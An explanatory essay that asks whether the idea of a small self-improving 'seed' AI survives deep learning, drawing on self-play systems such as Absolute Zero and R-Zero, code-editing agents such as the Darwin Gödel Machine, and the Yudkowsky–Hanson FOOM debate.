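Since 2025, several groups have tried to reproduce AlphaZero's success with language models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to invent programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the exercise works and that the answer is right.

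The model also earns a reward for choosing exercises of suitable difficulty. It tries each exercise several times and earns 1 minus its success rate, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. An exercise it solves one time in eight earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model towards exercises it can only just solve.

The trained models improved on mathematics tests even though they had practised only on code. A general model with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 percentage points on average, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. Zhao and colleagues report that, averaged across coding and mathematics tests, their models beat models trained on tens of thousands of exercises chosen by people.

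"Zero data" here means zero exercises written by people. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, which affected how much they gained. The model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier training on code amplified the gains. Their larger code models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

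The non-growth bound applies to the self-play stage. If the random numbers come from a short seed, the final model's complexity can exceed the pretrained model's by at most about the length of the training program, including the Python interpreter. The gains therefore came mainly from computation on information the model already had. Pretraining supplied the facts about the world, and self-play made some of them easier to use.

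Other systems have weaker ways to judge answers. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model play both a challenger, which writes increasingly difficult requests, and a solver, which answers them. R-Zero also has a challenger and a solver, but according to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), it picks questions that leave the solver uncertain and trains on answers it generates itself. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) followed R-Zero for ten rounds and found that many of its questions were invalid and that they clustered in a few types. Repairing the invalid questions improved the solver. The same paper introduces R-Quest, which also gives the model feedback on whether its questions are valid. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that answer questions by searching for information.

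| System | Outside help beyond the pretrained model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter that checks every answer | Up to 15.2 points better at mathematics |
| R-Zero | Very little, since it writes its own questions and answers | 11.57 points below the starting model after ten rounds |
| R-Quest | Stronger models, but only in the preparation stage | 5.75 points above the starting model after ten rounds |
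| Dr. Zero | Text that the agent finds by searching | Large early gains, then a plateau after the second round |

R-Zero and R-Quest both started from a 4-billion-weight model, and their scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. In the second round of *Dr. Zero*, the score of the 3-billion-weight model rose by 2.2% and that of the 7-billion-weight model fell from 0.372 to 0.360. The systems differ in models, tests and training time, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the judge. In the more direct comparison, between R-Zero and R-Quest, checking the questions turned a loss into a gain.

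A Python interpreter can still check programs correctly however good the solver becomes, just as the rules of chess can still determine who wins. Zenil thinks self-improvement across many subjects is harder, where the method of judging answers may need to improve too. For example, a system that studies an unfamiliar physical process has to choose what to measure and which experiments would distinguish the possible explanations. It can design the experiments itself, but it has to get the results from the physical world.

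## Does the idea of a small self-improving seed survive deep learning?

The idea partly survives. A small training program can grow into a strong predictor, but it doesn't rewrite its own code as it grows, and it needs an enormous amount of outside text. AI systems have recently begun to rewrite training programs, but the ones that do it well are large trained models, so they only loosely fit the idea of a small seed.

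### From Turing's child machine to the seed

The idea of growing a mind from a small program predates the term "seed". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers, each producing 1,000 digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write a human-level mind by hand, about a billion digits in all. Turing suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains "so little mechanism" that something like it would be easy to program. Hall estimates that the education would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

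Turing's child machine learns from a teacher and never edits its own program, so it describes deep learning fairly well. The idea that machines could build better machines came from others. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a successor better than itself. John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones.

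Yudkowsky's seed AI combines a small starting program with feedback from self-improvement. His original proposal was more cautious than LessWrong's definition, in which the program starts with very little intelligence. He did not expect a program with no intelligence to make itself intelligent, and he thought human programmers would do nearly all the early work. He expected self-improvement to start to matter only once the program had some general intelligence to apply to its own design.

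The popular version of the idea makes four claims, which can be true or false separately:

- The starting program is small.
- The program rewrites its own code.
- Each rewrite makes the next one easier.
- The program needs little from outside.

Yampolskiy counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it gets better at improving itself. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection only modifies itself, and a program that tunes its settings improves only until it runs out of easy gains. Adding hardware, such as more memory, doesn't count either, though inventing a faster kind of memory does. By this standard, training the same network design at ten times the size is not self-improvement, even if the result is much more capable.

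### How small can the start be?

The training program for a large model probably fits in a few tens of megabytes, and the core of the algorithm takes a few kilobytes. If the seed is whatever program developers start with, it is small. But a training program cannot improve its own code. By the time a system can do that, it contains the weights of a large network.

Yampolskiy says nobody knows the minimum size of a seed. He speculates that it would need roughly human-level intelligence, and that if the smallest one were very short, people might find it by trying every program. That could only work for extremely short programs, because a machine testing 10¹⁸ programs a second for the whole age of the universe would get through about 2¹¹⁸, enough to cover every program of up to 14 characters. Karpathy's microgpt, the bare training algorithm, has about 8,000 characters. The searchers would also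 have to recognise a seed when they found one, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program is intelligent.

Yampolskiy also suggests assuming that the seed is the most capable AI in existence, because otherwise its developers would use the more capable one instead. On that assumption, the best candidate for a seed today is a leading trained model, whose weights take up terabytes.

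One way to defend the small start is to add a few lines to a training program that give the finished model a copy of the program's code, tell it to improve the code, and run the result. The whole program would still be short, but it would have to learn from a large corpus before it began to improve its own code. This version gives up the claim that a seed needs little from outside, but keeps the other three.

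### Does a mind consist mostly of architecture or of content?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and called this "AI go FOOM". Part of the dispute was whether a seed can be small. They disagreed about how much of a mind is architecture (its general design) and how much is content (the many particular things it knows).

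*I Heart Cyc* (Hanson, 2008) praises Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat that spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had written in 1993 that content was the bottleneck and that the software existed to help collect it. Hanson concluded that if they were right, a sudden jump from a better architecture was less plausible. He later compared minds to cities, arguing that New York works well because millions of people got many details right, and that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one new city vastly better than all the others.

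Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with little more than counting and simple logic. Hanson answered that the same test would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky then pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He thought this was because human and chimpanzee brains are designed differently.

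Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Before training, a network treats its tokens as arbitrary numbers, so if someone consistently replaced each word in the corpus with a label, the network would learn the same patterns between the labels. It would pass a version of Yudkowsky's test that Cyc would fail. If someone changed the labels after training, the model could no longer talk to anyone, as Hanson said of people. The model also contains an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, though nobody typed it in as facts for a machine.

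In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with a simpler design than its predecessors. It used one neural network instead of two and reached superhuman level after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as some evidence for his side of the debate. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo later said much the same of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat many specialised programs with a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computation.

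The Go result is weak evidence about general intelligence, because the rules of Go supply everything the program needs. GPT-3 is better evidence but more mixed, since it learned its content from text. It supports Yudkowsky's view that programmers have to write little, but also Hanson's view that a capable system has to know a lot. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the side predictions the two men made during the debate and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better.

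### Would a 500-line seed make sudden progress likelier?

Some people forecast AI progress from the length of the seed's code. If a seed for human-level AI fits in 500 lines of Python, there are few places to make small improvements, so progress probably depends on a few insights and may come suddenly. If the seed needs gigabytes of source code, progress will come in many pieces from many people. Hanson's picture fits the second case, because companies would gain by sharing and trading content.

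But short code does not have to improve in large jumps. In Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asks anyone who thinks AI software improves more abruptly than other software to show this with data from many projects. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, provides a little data. Contestants made the program 31 times faster in 77 records, which is equivalent to cutting the time by about 4.4% with each record. Karpathy's agent cut the time for his larger run by 11% with 20 changes, an average of about 0.6% each.

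These are averages, and a few large steps may account for much of the contest's total. A public contest also rewards people for submitting small gains as soon as they find them. But the speedrun shows that a program of a few hundred lines can have room for dozens of separate improvements. The program's length is a poor guide to how many there are, because a single line can hold a setting with thousands of possible values, and the effect of each setting depends on the others.

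### Are the weights compiled code?

The claim about rewriting fits deep learning least well, because a training run can change a trillion weights without changing any of the program's code. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) says that researchers in the 2010s improved models mainly by letting training find better weights, while keeping the architecture, data, objective and code mostly fixed.

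The model also can't easily edit itself directly. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that neural networks would have a harder time self-improving than systems designed for it. A programmer can often find the slow part of a well-written program and replace it, because the parts are named. A network can have a trillion unlabelled numbers, and working out which way to move them generally requires running data through the network and measuring the errors, which is what training already does.

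One reply is that a neural network's weights resemble compiled code. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into instructions that the chip can execute. To improve software, they almost always edit the source and compile it again rather than edit the instructions directly. On this view, the training program is the network's source code. Since it is short and readable, an AI that understands machine learning could improve it and train a better successor, which could then do the same.

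The reply is right that a system can improve without understanding its own weights, but the comparison with a compiler leaves out the corpus. An ordinary compiler adds almost no information, so the compiled program is hardly more complex than the source. A trained model gets most of its complexity from the training text, so that text is most of its source code. For a hypothetical model with a 1 MB training program and a 43 TB compressed corpus, an AI that rewrites only the program is editing about one part in 43 million of the source.

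Its edits may still have a large effect, because that one megabyte of code determines how much the network learns from the text for a given amount of computation. An AI could also improve the corpus by filtering it or by writing exercises. But most of the facts in the text are about the world, and the AI can't improve them by editing.

Training a large model also takes months, far longer than recompiling ordinary software. If each generation took three months, ten generations would take two and a half years, even if the AI rewrote the code in a second. Small experiments would prevent some failed runs, but settings that work in small models do not always work in large ones.

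### Agents that edit code

Weston and Foerster sort self-improving systems by what they can change: weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. They describe full recursive self-improvement, in which a system would change all five, as theoretical. Existing systems each leave something important fixed.

| System | What it changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Code, architecture, data and objective |
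| Self-play on invented exercises | Weights and training data | Code, architecture and the program that checks answers |
| Karpathy's agent | A short training script | The agent's own model, the text and the test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model | The language model and the tests |

The last system is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed earlier. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) describes Schmidhuber's machine as one that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct in practice.

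The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by a group including the computer scientist Jeff Clune, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The system picks an agent from a growing collection, shows it a record of tasks it failed, and has it rewrite its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the collection if it still works. Because the system keeps many agents, one that looks unpromising at first can still lead to a better one.

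On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. On a second benchmark, in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine had given itself better file-editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Clune's group also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so earlier improvements could not help produce later ones. That version improved less, which is direct evidence that an improvement can make later improvements easier.

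The language model never changed, though, and it had already learned to program from a vast amount of text. The agent was improving how it used that ability. Better tools can probably improve a fixed model's results only up to a limit, and the experiment doesn't show how close 50% is to that limit.

In Karpathy's experiment, the agent edited a real training program, but the improvements did not make the agent itself better. The program trained a model at about the level of GPT-2, which could not have taken over the editing. The agent ran on a far larger model that stayed the same through all 700 experiments. For the process to improve the agent, someone would have to use the changes to train that larger model's successor.

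Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them on speeding up a program that trains a small language model. It reports that its models made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The starting program was equally short both times, so the ability to improve it was in the trained model that edited it, and the speedup grew because that model was better.

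A 52-fold speedup also depends heavily on how slow the starting program was. An agent can remove the same waste only once, so a second 52-fold gain from the same code is unlikely. Developers of leading models have already spent years speeding up their training programs, which leaves less waste to remove.

Schlak reported that, as of July 2026, AI could improve small pieces of its own software but could not produce a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who had recently finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should work on, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Anthropic's developers, for example, used AI to write more than 80% of their code but had to check it line by line. If a system can't tell a good change from a bad one, self-improvement may stop after the first round.

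Clune was more optimistic, putting the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has expertise in the question but also a financial interest, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Yudkowsky explains the difference between improvement and recursive improvement with an example about money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his total earnings then grow in a straight line, by $100,500 a year. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments in more bonds. Karpathy's agent is like the first bond, because it produced a real gain that nobody reinvested in the agent.

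Yudkowsky writes the difference as two equations in his 2008 essay, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*. If a fixed source of effort produces progress y, then y = f(t), and progress depends only on time. If progress feeds back into the source of effort, then dy/dt = f(y), and the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. He does not claim that anyone can solve such an equation for a real AI. He argues that feeding a process back into itself should make it either run out quickly or explode, because only an exact balance would produce steady growth.

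Some self-improving programs have soon stopped improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total would level off at about 24%. Lenat's program Eurisko, which modified its own rules for discovering things, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled.

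The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, which Yampolskiy summarises, assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design better AI. Hanson doubts that this holds for long, because people make the easiest improvements first. He also points out that it is easy to write down a model in which something explodes, and that such a model is little evidence that it will.

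A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. Every time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. But suppose also that improvements get harder to find, so that each doubling of efficiency takes c times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes c/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year:

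| c | Years for each of the first four doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | Any number of doublings fits into four years, until some other limit applies |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady growth |
| 3 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | Ten doublings take 113 years |

Yudkowsky is right that growth stays steady forever only if c is exactly 2. But growth looks steady for a long time if c is close to 2. If c is 1.9, ten doublings take about eight years, and if c is 2.1, they take about twelve and a half. Either way, software would become a thousand times more efficient in roughly a decade, with no visible collapse or explosion.

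Nobody knows c for AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. This measures how fast people improved the software, but it does not give c, because the number of researchers and their computing budgets were growing at the same time. Some of the gain may also have come from better data, since the models in such comparisons were trained on different text.

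The calculation assumes that AI does everything. If AI does only part of the work, the part people still do limits the speed. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time. If AI made coding instant, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. AI could therefore write most of a company's code without doubling its rate of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. This is also the company's own assessment, and it covers a period when people still directed the work. The finding is consistent with useful help from AI but shows no sign yet of compounding.

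This argument about feedback applies equally to a trillion-weight model that improves itself in a large data centre, so rapid self-improvement can remain a worry even if the idea of a small seed fails.

### Is there a threshold for unlimited improvement?

Hall asks whether there is some level of ability beyond which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical property universality, by analogy with computers, which can run any program once they have a few basic operations. He distinguishes it from human-level intelligence, because if people can build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI can presumably build another one, but neither of them can necessarily build anything better.

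Hall finds serious evidence against such a threshold. Chimpanzees learn many things but will never build an AI as intelligent as themselves. Every attempt to build a program that could keep learning without limit had stalled, including Lenat's. A learner also needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but stronger assumptions reduce the kinds of things it can learn.

One of Hall's arguments on the other side uses Solomonoff's predictor, which can find any computable pattern. No program can run it, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. Legg's proof, which appeared the year before Hall's paper, limits these approximations. To keep improving, they must either become more complex, which a closed program can hardly do, or run for impossibly long, like the predictor in Lemma 6.2. So a closed program has no fixed limit, but it can't keep improving indefinitely within a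 practical running time.

Hall finds the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, die, and get stuck in their ways, yet science has gone on learning with no visible limit. He concludes that a single average mind may fall just below the threshold, while a community of minds at the level of research scientists is above it. Self-improvement could therefore take off only once there were many AIs at that level, so he expects the process to be slower than some writers feared.

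Hall argues that communities succeed because their members have different assumptions, so that somebody's assumptions eventually fit the problem. Developers can now run thousands of copies of one model at once, but the copies share the same weights and so probably many of the same blind spots. Giving them different instructions or training them on different data would help, though it is unclear how much. The large collection of agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine served a similar purpose, but all of them used the same language model.

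### What has to come from outside

A program that receives no outside information can gain almost no Kolmogorov complexity, but it can gain a lot of skill, as AlphaZero did. Yampolskiy leaves open whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system, and suggests that controlling access to outside information might be a way to control how fast it happens.

The code-editing agents all rely on outside information, both for what they know and for testing their changes. The large model behind Karpathy's agent had already learned from human text, and the agent kept a change only if the small model got better at predicting text outside its training data. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed bugs that people had found and tests that people had written.

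Past advances in AI have usually needed new data along with new code. Weston and Foerster point out that AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning into computer vision in 2012, depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Transformers needed web text, and the training methods that turned language models into assistants needed people to label examples. An AI that could rewrite only its training code would lack the new data. Weston and Foerster think people should aim to work with AI systems to improve AI, partly because they expect this to be faster than leaving people out, and partly because it gives people more chances to steer the work.

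Schmidhuber expects the larger change to come when AI can act in the physical world as well as a person can. Robots that can operate the machines that make robots could build more robots, and the computers that run them. Self-improvement would then include hardware, which Yampolskiy's definition allows as long as the system designs better hardware and doesn't merely buy more. Unlike a small program growing by itself, such a system would need factories, energy and raw materials.

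### How to tell the two readings apart

If the training program is the seed, changes to its code should keep producing better models even when the data and computation are held fixed. If the models' strength comes mainly from data, computation and the large model that edits the code, those gains should run out.

The speedrun holds the target, the hardware and the text roughly fixed, and its 31-fold gain shows that code alone can matter a great deal. But the contest measures only the time to reach one modest level of performance, and people supplied most of the ideas. A more informative experiment would give an AI a fixed corpus and a fixed amount of computation and have it rewrite the program that trains its successor, which would then do the same. In a control group, the original AI would make all the changes over the same number of rounds. If each new model improved the program more than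 the original AI could, the gains would be compounding. If the two groups did equally well, the gains would come from the original model.

Researchers could do this first with small models, which take little compute to train, but a small model may not be able to edit code usefully at all. Finding the smallest model that can would answer part of the question. Researchers could give models of many sizes the same training program to improve and measure how the gains change with the number of weights. If a model with a few hundred million weights could make lasting improvements to its own training code, a seed could be fairly small even after it had learned. If useful edits appeared only above hundreds of billions of weights, the self-improving system would have to be very large, unlike Turing's nearly empty notebook.

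A more direct test would use networks that output changes to their own weights or architecture. If such networks gained little over ordinary training even after researchers had worked hard on them, that would count against the original idea of a program that understands and redesigns itself. It would not rule out the slower route, in which a large model rewrites its training code and the next model takes months to train.
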